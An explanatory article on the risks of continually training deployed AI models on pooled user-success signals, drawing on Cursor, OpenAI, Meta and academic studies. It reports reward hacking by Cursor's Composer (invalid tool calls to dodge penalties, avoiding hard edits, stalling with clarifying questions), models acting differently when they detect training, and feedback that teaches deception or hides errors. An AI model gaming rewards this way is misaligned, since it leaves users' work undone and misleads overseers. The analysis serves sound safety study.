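# Risks of training deployed AI models on the pooled success of their users

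## What it means to train a model on its users' success

Some AI models continue to learn after their release. The developer records whether people got what they wanted from the model, pools these records from many users, and uses them to update the one model they all share. For example, programmers keep some of the lines a coding assistant suggests and delete others, and the developer adjusts the assistant to suggest more of what they keep. A model trained this way should improve at the work people actually bring to it. The risks arise because training increases whatever the developer counts as success, for whichever users are in the records.

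A *success signal* is a recorded sign that a user reached a goal, such as an edit the programmer kept, a support ticket that stayed closed, or a deal that both sides signed. The *pool* is all the users whose success signals go into the same update.

### Weights, rewards and frozen models

A language model is a network of simple units joined by a very large number of connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Learning, in the strict sense, means adjusting these weights. They start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training changes them little by little until inputs lead to useful outputs.

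*Reinforcement learning* is one way to train a model on its users' success. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure for ChatGPT. The developer gives the model a prompt, lets it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and then changes the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly, such as whether an answer helped. If a response scores well on the proxy without helping, training still makes responses like it more likely.

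Most developers do all of this before release and then freeze the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to compare this with learning after release. A frozen CodeBot serves people for months without changing, until its developer collects feedback, trains a second version, tests it and releases it. Under *online training*, the developer repeatedly updates the model on data from its current use, so each acceptance, rejection or correction feeds into the weights while people are still working with it. After six months, CodeBot's weights differ from the ones the evaluators tested. The example slightly overstates the difference, since a company that retrains on users' ratings every few months is also learning from pooled feedback, but more slowly and with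 tests between versions.

Online training also differs from the "memory" that many chatbots offer. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks it up in stored text. That text affects only that user, and deleting it removes the effect. A change to the weights affects everyone who uses them, and according to the Oxford paper, nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was already updating its Tab model several times a day. Tools for training models on their use have since reached ordinary businesses. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Microsoft's Foundry platform lets a company's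 experts rate an agent's work, compares the agent with real-world results, and applies reinforcement learning to supported models using the company's own data, so the pool can be a single firm.

### Why developers want to learn from real work

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. Patel says they are betting that a model will develop general problem-solving skill if it is trained on millions of tasks with checkable answers in thousands of artificial environments.

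Patel doubts that a checkable answer is enough. The task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it repeatedly from the same starting point, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Programming is grindable because a developer can copy a software repository a thousand times and set a thousand agents to build the same missing feature. Shopping on a live website is not, since Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots in its checkout. Developers can build replicas of such sites, and Patel expects that this may soon solve computer use. But nobody can build a replica of a lawsuit, an election campaign or a young company. Results take months or years, and no one can rerun events with a single move changed to find out which move mattered.

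For work like that, the useful information appears only in deployment: what people ask of the model, how their organisations are structured, and which mistakes the model tends to make. Patel estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and regards it as mostly wasted as a means of improving the model.

Engineers at Cursor make a narrower version of the argument from experience. Code is about as easy to simulate as any field, yet Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, found that simulation still falls short in reproducing the user, who is harder to copy than a computer. Researchers can build models that imitate users, but these introduce errors of their own. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that neither more expensive human annotation nor more faithful simulation can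 cover the variety of real use.

How much this matters depends on how well skills learned in simulation transfer to other tasks, which Patel concedes is an open empirical question. The essay also presents the opposing argument that a model can benefit from on-the-job experience without changing its weights. A model already learns within a session from the text in its *context window*, and it needs far fewer examples there than in training. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If the window could hold that much work, the model might learn the job the same way, with its weights frozen. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that models are getting better at writing notes for their successors and finding things in long contexts, and predicts that this mundane approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer,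 expects that simply scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel's main reply is about memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token of context (a word or part of one) takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory. Training the same model stored about 0.075 bits per token in its weights, roughly 35 million times less. The larger representation allows fast learning within a session, but it takes too much memory to keep growing across millions of sessions. This seems a strong objection to one endless context for everybody. It is weaker against a separate six-month context for each firm, which is closer to what the other side proposes. If the other side is right, pooled training may stay confined to narrow products such as code completion, where companies already do it.

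### Why they pool

Training the lessons into the weights again requires many examples. A person may learn plenty from a single session, but with present methods one session provides too little data to improve a capable model. According to Patel, every online-learning model that has shipped successfully has therefore had to learn the same thing across millions of users. Cursor's Tab trains on a single objective, which edits people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues likewise report that their training signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress.

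Serving costs also favor sharing weights among users. In a follow-up essay of August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests are using the same weights at once. A large company might generate enough traffic to keep its own version, but running private weights for one person could be a hundred times less computationally efficient. Individuals are therefore the most likely to share weights with strangers.

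Patel treats pooling as a limitation to overcome, because the most valuable things to learn in a workplace are specific to it and do not fit into a shared training run. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) suggests that overcoming it may be possible. It presents a method that learns from what a user writes next. Roughly, the model that sees the user's follow-up message acts as teacher to the same model without it. After training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the model followed instructions better on standard tests. The same method could also adapt a model to one individual. But in the August essay, Patel expects developers to eventually merge such individual lessons back into the main model, so what a model learns from one person may still end up being pooled.

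### Signs of success

A hypothetical assistant with one set of weights serves several kinds of people, each of whom uses it for something ordinary.

| User | What the user counts as success | Who else it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The code still works a month later | People who rely on the software |
| Tenant | The landlord returns the deposit | The landlord |
| Landlord | The deposit stays with the landlord | The tenant |
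| Buyer | A signed deal at a low price | The seller |
| Seller | A signed deal at a high price | The buyer |
| Fraudster | The target sends the money | The target |

The developer cannot directly observe what the middle column lists. It has only indirect evidence, and the accuracy of that evidence varies considerably.

*Engagement* is how much people use the product, measured by clicks, minutes and return visits. A tenant who comes back every evening for a month scores high on engagement but may still not have a usable answer. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time and clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, on the theory that they return to useful things, but return visits are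 still a measure of engagement.

*Expressed satisfaction* is what users report, typically with a thumbs-up. The tenant may give one to a confident letter that cites the wrong law. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model, and later judged that user feedback had probably amplified the model's turn towards flattery. In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against answers that please users only briefly, but people can stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time.

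*Immediate task success* is a sign that the user took up the work, such as when the programmer accepts an edit or the tenant sends the letter. It shows that the work looked good enough to use. It records an action rather than an opinion, and it arrives within seconds or minutes.

*Downstream success* is the result the user wanted, such as code that still works, a tenant winning a dispute, or a buyer and seller signing a deal. Customers increasingly want this from AI products, and OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) tells finance chiefs to look past seats and active users to "work accomplished". It is also the slowest signal to collect and the hardest to interpret, since a tenant may win because the landlord missed a deadline. Developers will be tempted by signals that arrive earlier and are easier to collect. Even for the long, consequential work in Patel's forecast for the end of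 2027, the signal is expressed satisfaction. An assistant works alongside someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs up sends the week's lessons into the base model.

### The pooled objective and what it leaves out

Whichever signal the developer picks, pooled training tries to raise a weighted average of success:

J(θ) = Σ w_u E[s_u]

Here θ is the *shared weights*, the single set of model parameters used to answer every user. The success of user u is s_u, for instance 1 if the user reached the goal and 0 if not, and E[s_u] is its average over the user's tasks and the randomness in the model's answers. The factor w_u, which is not one of the network's weights, is how much user u counts. These factors add up to one, and J is the *pooled objective*. In practice the developer has to replace s_u with a recorded success signal.

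Federated learning, in which many devices train a common model without handing over their data, uses a closely related formula. It minimises a weighted average of the devices' errors, and *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging* (2021) notes that the resulting model may serve some participants much worse than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one model must serve users who want different things, a weighted sum of their rewards (plus a constant) is essentially the only way to combine those rewards into a well-defined goal. The paper's training objective also subtracts a standard penalty for straying too far from an earlier model, which limits how much training can change behaviour.

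In one of their examples, two equally common types of user score three possible answers. The first type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the second type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so averaging selects the second answer, and half the users get the answer they like least. The same weights can still produce a different answer for each type if the conversation reveals which type of user is present.

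*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a respectable argument for summing over people, based on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, that society's preferences obey them too and treat people alike, and that society is indifferent between outcomes whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports using a sum in J, but not limiting that sum to the pool of users, because society includes the fraudster's target and the pool may not. The theorem also concerns how well off people are, and winning a dispute or closing a sale is at best a rough guide to that.

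The first omission is the *third party*, a person whom the model's work affects but whose outcome is not in the pool. Suppose a tenant and a landlord dispute a deposit, and the developer scores users by whether they end up with the money. If both use the assistant and count equally, one side's gain cancels the other's loss. If only the landlord uses it, the tenant's loss is not counted, and J rises each time the assistant helps the landlord keep a deposit, whether or not the landlord was entitled to it.

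J also has no term for whether a goal was worth serving. In a pool of 1,000 equally weighted users, five of them fraudsters, an update that lifts the fraudsters' success rate from 20 to 60 per cent raises J by 0.002, as much as the same improvement for five programmers. A more faithful success signal makes this worse, because a downstream signal rewards the message that got the money, while a fraudster's thumbs-up only rewards one that looks persuasive. To prevent this, the developer has to add something from outside the formula, such as a rule about whose successes enter the pool or a separate score for harm.

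## How a deployed model learns from its users

Online training runs in a loop. The developer releases a version of the model, records what people do with its output, converts the records into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. It then releases the new version and repeats the process with records from that version. Engineers call each saved version of the weights a *checkpoint*. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published accounts of two such loops. One trains Tab, which suggests the next change as a programmer types. The other trains Composer, an agent that handles whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code.

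### From a keystroke to a reward

Tab makes a prediction each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the editor displays it if the model is confident enough. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. The editor records either reaction without having to ask for feedback.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

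0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show suggestions above that cut-off and nothing below it. The developer sets the cut-off by choosing the rewards. A reward of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one would move it to 40 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

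To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method. The policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that the model takes action a (here, a particular suggestion) in situation s (the current state of the code). Because the model chooses partly at random, it tries a variety of suggestions, and the method makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The direction in which to move the weights is

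∇J = E[R(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change to the weights that would make that suggestion more probable. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. J is now the average recorded reward.

The new Tab model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate is 28 per cent higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model shows 79, programmers still accept about 30, and the number they have to ignore falls from 70 to 49. The new model helps programmers concentrate by leaving out bad suggestions, but the number of useful ones hardly increases.

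### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

The formula for ∇J holds only if the suggestions come from the model being updated. Researchers call such data *on-policy*. Once the weights change, the stored records come from a previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to find out how people respond to it.

Suppose the records show that programmers prefer shorter suggestions, and an update makes suggestions shorter. A second update on the same records would shorten them again, because those records contain the old, long suggestions and no reactions to very short ones. Fresh data would show when shortening had stopped helping. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the Composer loop fast, since training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it improves the objective. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next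 step takes one and a half to two hours.

Batches must be large because each reaction carries little information. A programmer may reject a good suggestion because they were typing quickly or had changed their mind. If the true acceptance rate is 30 per cent, the rate in a sample of 100 suggestions is typically off by about 4.6 percentage points, while the rate in a sample of a million is off by about 0.05. An improvement of a fifth of a point would be detectable only in the larger sample. Training is harder than detecting an improvement, because it requires working out which features of the suggestions made the difference.

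Fresh data requires a short collection period, but a large batch normally takes a long one. Tab can have both because it handles 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million between checkpoints. A product with a few thousand users would have to train on either stale or very noisy data.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, and training on real use supplements this. Besides including real people, real use gives the model no simulated environment to detect. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

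Jackson and colleagues described the live loop in March 2026. Software in the editor converts what users do into signals. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint and reduce them to rewards. The training system then calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights. Engineers run the new version through tests, including CursorBench, the company's collection of programming tasks, to check that it has not become significantly worse. If it passes, they deploy it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

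The company ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. It ran the test in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The evidence comes from a real product with real users, and all three changes are in the right direction. But Jackson and colleagues published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error with the figures. The first two measures are also close to what the loop rewards, so they show that training improved the kind of measure it targeted, but not whether the code was better. A programmer can keep a faulty edit for months, and the share of edits that people keep can also rise because the model stops attempting difficult ones.

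### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The same post describes two cases of *reward hacking* (raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure). In one of them, Composer learned to stop attempting difficult edits.

The other case involved *tool calls*, the structured commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores +1 and failure −1, a task with a 20 per cent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, whereas a discarded attempt brings no penalty.

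Jackson and colleagues do not explain how a model can learn from examples left out of training. The likely reason is that the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so whenever training makes valid calls on hard tasks less likely, it makes the alternatives more likely. Those alternatives include broken calls, which training never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

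Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depends on the edits it makes. The model earned no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not simply penalise questions. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. The editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

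Tab's reward has almost the same structure, since showing nothing earns zero, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion with a poor chance of being accepted. This is the intended behaviour in an autocomplete tool, because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug is much worse off if it avoids the job, so the rule that worked well for Tab would be a loophole for the agent.

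### Whether real users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in how data is collected, how it is turned into signals, or how the reward is designed. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw that needs fixing.

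Users' reactions have some value for training. People bring needs that no benchmark designer anticipated, and they will be annoyed by an agent that keeps failing to edit their code. A short training cycle also lets the company release a correction the same day, but a new reward hack can reach users just as quickly.

But the two published cases are weak support for the claim. Cursor found the clarifying questions by monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that user complaints exposed the broken tool calls. In the tool-call case, the pipeline discarded the examples in which users had reason to be dissatisfied, so their dissatisfaction could not affect the reward through those examples. In the Cursor case, a user who patiently answered the questions would have looked cooperative. Engineers still had to notice a pattern and work out its cause.

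Users can expose a hack only if they notice the failure and react in time, in a way the software records. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An hour is long enough to notice that a program will not start, but a security hole may stay hidden for a year. If the hidden fault also makes the code look simpler or arrive faster, users will reward it. The post could include only hacks that someone had detected, and the two known hacks were both ways of visibly not doing the work, which is the easiest kind to detect.

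The post argues more generally that training a model to increase a reward that truly captures what users want makes the model better by definition. This is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want. Real use can reveal some of those failures, so it is a useful addition to monitoring but a poor reason to monitor less.

Longer tasks will change which faults users can notice. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between messages. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They should notice if an agent never finishes, but each judgment would cover more steps they hadn't seen, and there would be fewer judgments to fill a batch. The team is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would shrink the pool of feedback further.

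### What Cursor did next, and what other companies have confirmed

Cursor's later announcements put more weight on other methods. In its May 2026 account of Composer 2.5, Cursor wrote that a single attempt at a task can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it harder to tell which step earned the reward. Cursor therefore added reinforcement learning with written feedback on particular points in the attempt.

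Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes a model that the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which recorded a wide range of developers' and agents' interactions with code and software tools. This confirms that the companies trained on users' activity at very large scale, but the process differs from Composer's loop. Grok 4.5 learned from records of that activity, and its reinforcement learning used purpose-built environments in which engineers had specified how to verify a solution. The training data also accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the benchmark Cursor uses to check new versions of Composer.

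SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks. Neither announcement mentions rewards from live users, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop continues. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a longer training run on harder tasks, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. On 30 November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build but kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. Because Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5 and is also sold outside the editor, lessons from Cursor's users can now reach people who have never used the editor.

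OpenAI has confirmed using a slower form of learning from users in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, whose training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Microsoft sells tools that let a company train models on its own results, but their sale does not show which customers use them this way.

GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, may also have learned from its users, though this is inferred rather than confirmed. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found a small filter in Copilot that scored each situation on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15 per cent, Copilot showed no suggestion. The Tab team's "best guess" is that GitHub had trained the filter to predict acceptance. If so, the filter learned from users, but the language model behind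 it may not have changed. The team describes its own approach as unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning from replies and tool outputs

An accept button provides a simple reward, but most work with an agent has no such button. The available evidence is what happens next, such as a complaint from the user, an error message or a passing test. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from this evidence while people continue to use the agent, and tests it on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a personal computer.

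The system sends each response and what followed it to a second model that acts as judge. The judge scores the response +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. Having to repeat a request counts against the response, and a passing test counts in its favour. Wang and colleagues call this the *evaluative signal*.

The judge also decides whether the next message contains a usable correction. "You should have checked the file first" does, while "thanks, looks good" does not. If there is a correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and asks the same model how probable each word of its response would now be. Training moves the unhinted model towards these hinted probabilities, so the user's remark affects individual words as well as the overall score. This is the *directive signal*. The total loss, the quantity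 that training reduces, is a weighted sum:

L = w₁ L_evaluative + w₂ L_directive

with both weights set to 1 by default. Hints can destabilise training if they suggest a response very unlike anything the model would have written. The system therefore generates several hints, selects the one whose likely words overlap most with the model's own, and caps the size of the change for each word. Serving, judging and training run separately, so nobody has to wait for an update.

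In the main experiment, another language model played three users who delegated tasks based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The measure was the number of sessions before the agent satisfied a user's preference on the first attempt three times in a row. When the three users shared one set of weights, the full method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for the evaluative signal alone and 29.7 for the directive signal alone. With a separate model for each user, the full method took 15.0.

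Two existing memory systems, which store notes and leave the weights frozen, took 15.1 sessions each in the separate setting. Training the weights therefore had almost no advantage over storing notes until the users were pooled. This result is direct, if small, evidence that pooling can help. But each user brought a different kind of task, so the model could tell from the request which style to use. The experiment did not test what happens when users want opposite things from the same request.

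The criteria for success all concerned presentation, so an agent could satisfy them with bad mathematics. The student objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, the assistant objected to grading shorter than 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!" The student wanted to hide the use of AI from the people grading the homework, who in this story were using the same agent. The training system rewarded hiding the use of AI in the same way as it rewarded friendly comments.

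Wang and colleagues also applied the method to agents that operate software, where a machine produces the next state. In a tool-use task, adding the judge's step-by-step scores to the final result raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 after 250 training steps. For agents working with graphical interfaces, the same addition raised performance from 0.31 to 0.33, measured on the training tasks.

### Self-distillation from the user's next message

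*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* dispenses with the separate judge. Its method, *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), uses the model's own reading of the follow-up message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model answers yes and adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. SDPO then takes the following steps:

1. It keeps the original request x, the response y and the user's next message o.
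2. It computes how probable each token of y was when the model had seen only x.
3. It recomputes those probabilities with o added to the prompt as a hint about the future.
4. It makes tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The score for token i is

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. In the example, the surplus explanation gets negative scores, and the model learns to leave it out the next time, when there is no complaint to read. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions about users and about how the model responds to the hint, this procedure raises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. As in the pooled objective, third parties do not enter the calculation.

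The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback. They repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen3-8B, with a random sample of the same size.

| Test (Qwen3-8B) | Before | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
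| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and training on the random sample slightly reduced the score for mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general chat but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. When the researchers trained that model only to imitate the answers in the conversations, its chat score dropped to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' reactions. Older OpenAI models had written those answers, so the data was not on-policy. The experiment shows that real messages contain a usable signal, but it did not include the full loop with live users.

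Style changed much faster than ability. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries, the updated model beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. Patel's point that one session holds too little data to improve a capable model may therefore hold for skills but much less for style. In a large pool, other people's messages would dilute one person's preference, but a preference that many users share could spread quickly.

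Some failures also don't show up in the user's next message. If the user leaves, there is no next message, so the model isn't updated. When users changed the subject, the scores were usually close to zero and sometimes weakly positive, which suggests that the model tends to treat a change of topic as neutral or mildly positive feedback. A user who gives up on an answer and changes the subject can therefore look much the same as one who is satisfied.

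The researchers warn that users' follow-up messages may reward answers that are evasive, misleading or against the developer's rules, and that users could exploit repeated updates to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. SDPO filters out much of the irrelevant feedback, but by itself it cannot distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. The researchers suggest that developers might write principles into the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets users' messages. They also call for transparency and consent in collecting the conversations.

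## When recorded success is not real success

Mistaking a change of subject for satisfaction is one of many possible errors in the record of success. A large pool averages out most random errors, but some errors consistently favour one kind of bad answer. Such errors can occur when the harm arrives after the user has scored the answer, when the user cannot see what the model did, or when failures are missing from the record.

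### Harm that arrives after the score

In a simulated conversation from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot recommends a $1,010 set and claims it has 8K, although the product data don't specify its resolution. The customer buys it. A rating taken at the end of the chat would probably be high, and higher than if the chatbot had truthfully answered that the cheapest set known to have 8K costs $1,438. The customer discovers the problem only after the chatbot has been rewarded.

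With personal advice, the harm can take longer to appear and may fall on someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic model, meaning one that flatters and agrees too readily, or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, and that person could not rate them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations and found that a sycophantic model changed how they approached their close relationships. Given a choice, most participants picked the sycophantic model, because the conversation was easy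 and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

### Work the user cannot see

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents small programming jobs for which they could write and save their own tools. In one case, an agent had to unpack an archive of files and then received a second archive, which might contain a path that makes a careless tool write outside the chosen folder. Across 25 such pairs of tasks and eight leading models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. A careless tool and a careful one both put the files where the user wanted them, so a thumbs-up could not show which one the agent had used.

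The experiment shows how much a satisfied user can miss, though it did not train anything on users' scores. A model trained on such scores could learn to exploit what users miss. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 showing that when people cannot fully observe an assistant's actions, their feedback can teach it to deceive them, for instance by withholding information that would lower its score. In simulations, chatbots have learned to lie about bookings. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found deployed or experimental models hiding errors, though this does not establish that users' scores taught them to do so.

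### People who drop out of the record

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to a post in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a thread on Intercom's forum, the customer must stay silent for 24 hours for a soft resolution to count, and Intercom deducts it if the customer later reopens the conversation.

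The deduction catches some failures, but it misses customers who give up and may miss those who phone instead. Another forum thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (August 2026), asked whether any company measured this.

Intercom uses the rule for billing, and there is no evidence that it trains Fin on the rule. As a training reward, the rule would reward an agent when customers give up, even if their problems are unsolved. Suppose 100 customers contact a support agent. It solves the problems of 60, another 25 leave in silence, and 15 ask for a person. The rule counts the first two groups as successes, so the recorded success rate is 85 per cent. If an update then makes it harder to reach a person and 10 of those 15 give up, the recorded rate rises to 95 per cent, though the agent still solves only 60 problems. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar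 flaw by making broken tool calls, which the pipeline discarded.

### BlenderBot and the value of a reply

A user's leaving can also count as failure. Meta's experimental chatbot BlenderBot talked with the public from August 2022 to January 2023. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million of its messages to study what could be learned from people's reactions. One of the paper's signals marked the chatbot's last message as bad if the user stopped replying.

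The researchers trained a classifier to predict each signal. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest predicted score. This showed what each signal would favour without changing BlenderBot's weights. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original model's, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

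| Signal | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding the chatbot for getting any reply brought no improvement and produced the most controversial messages, which Pang and colleagues suggest may have provoked people into answering once more. Rewarding long replies brought the largest improvement but also made the chatbot more unfriendly, and a long reply can be a tirade. Rewarding joyful replies brought nearly as large an improvement and halved the controversial messages. However, the researchers note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or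 misfortune.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta later applied full reinforcement learning to a simpler signal, the heart (or "Love Reaction") that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, which tied the signal to a form of engagement.

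About one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the reader liked it but never uses emoji.

The researchers combined this reward with two others, helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), which they had trained on expert annotators' judgments. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. They produced three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each version.

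| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

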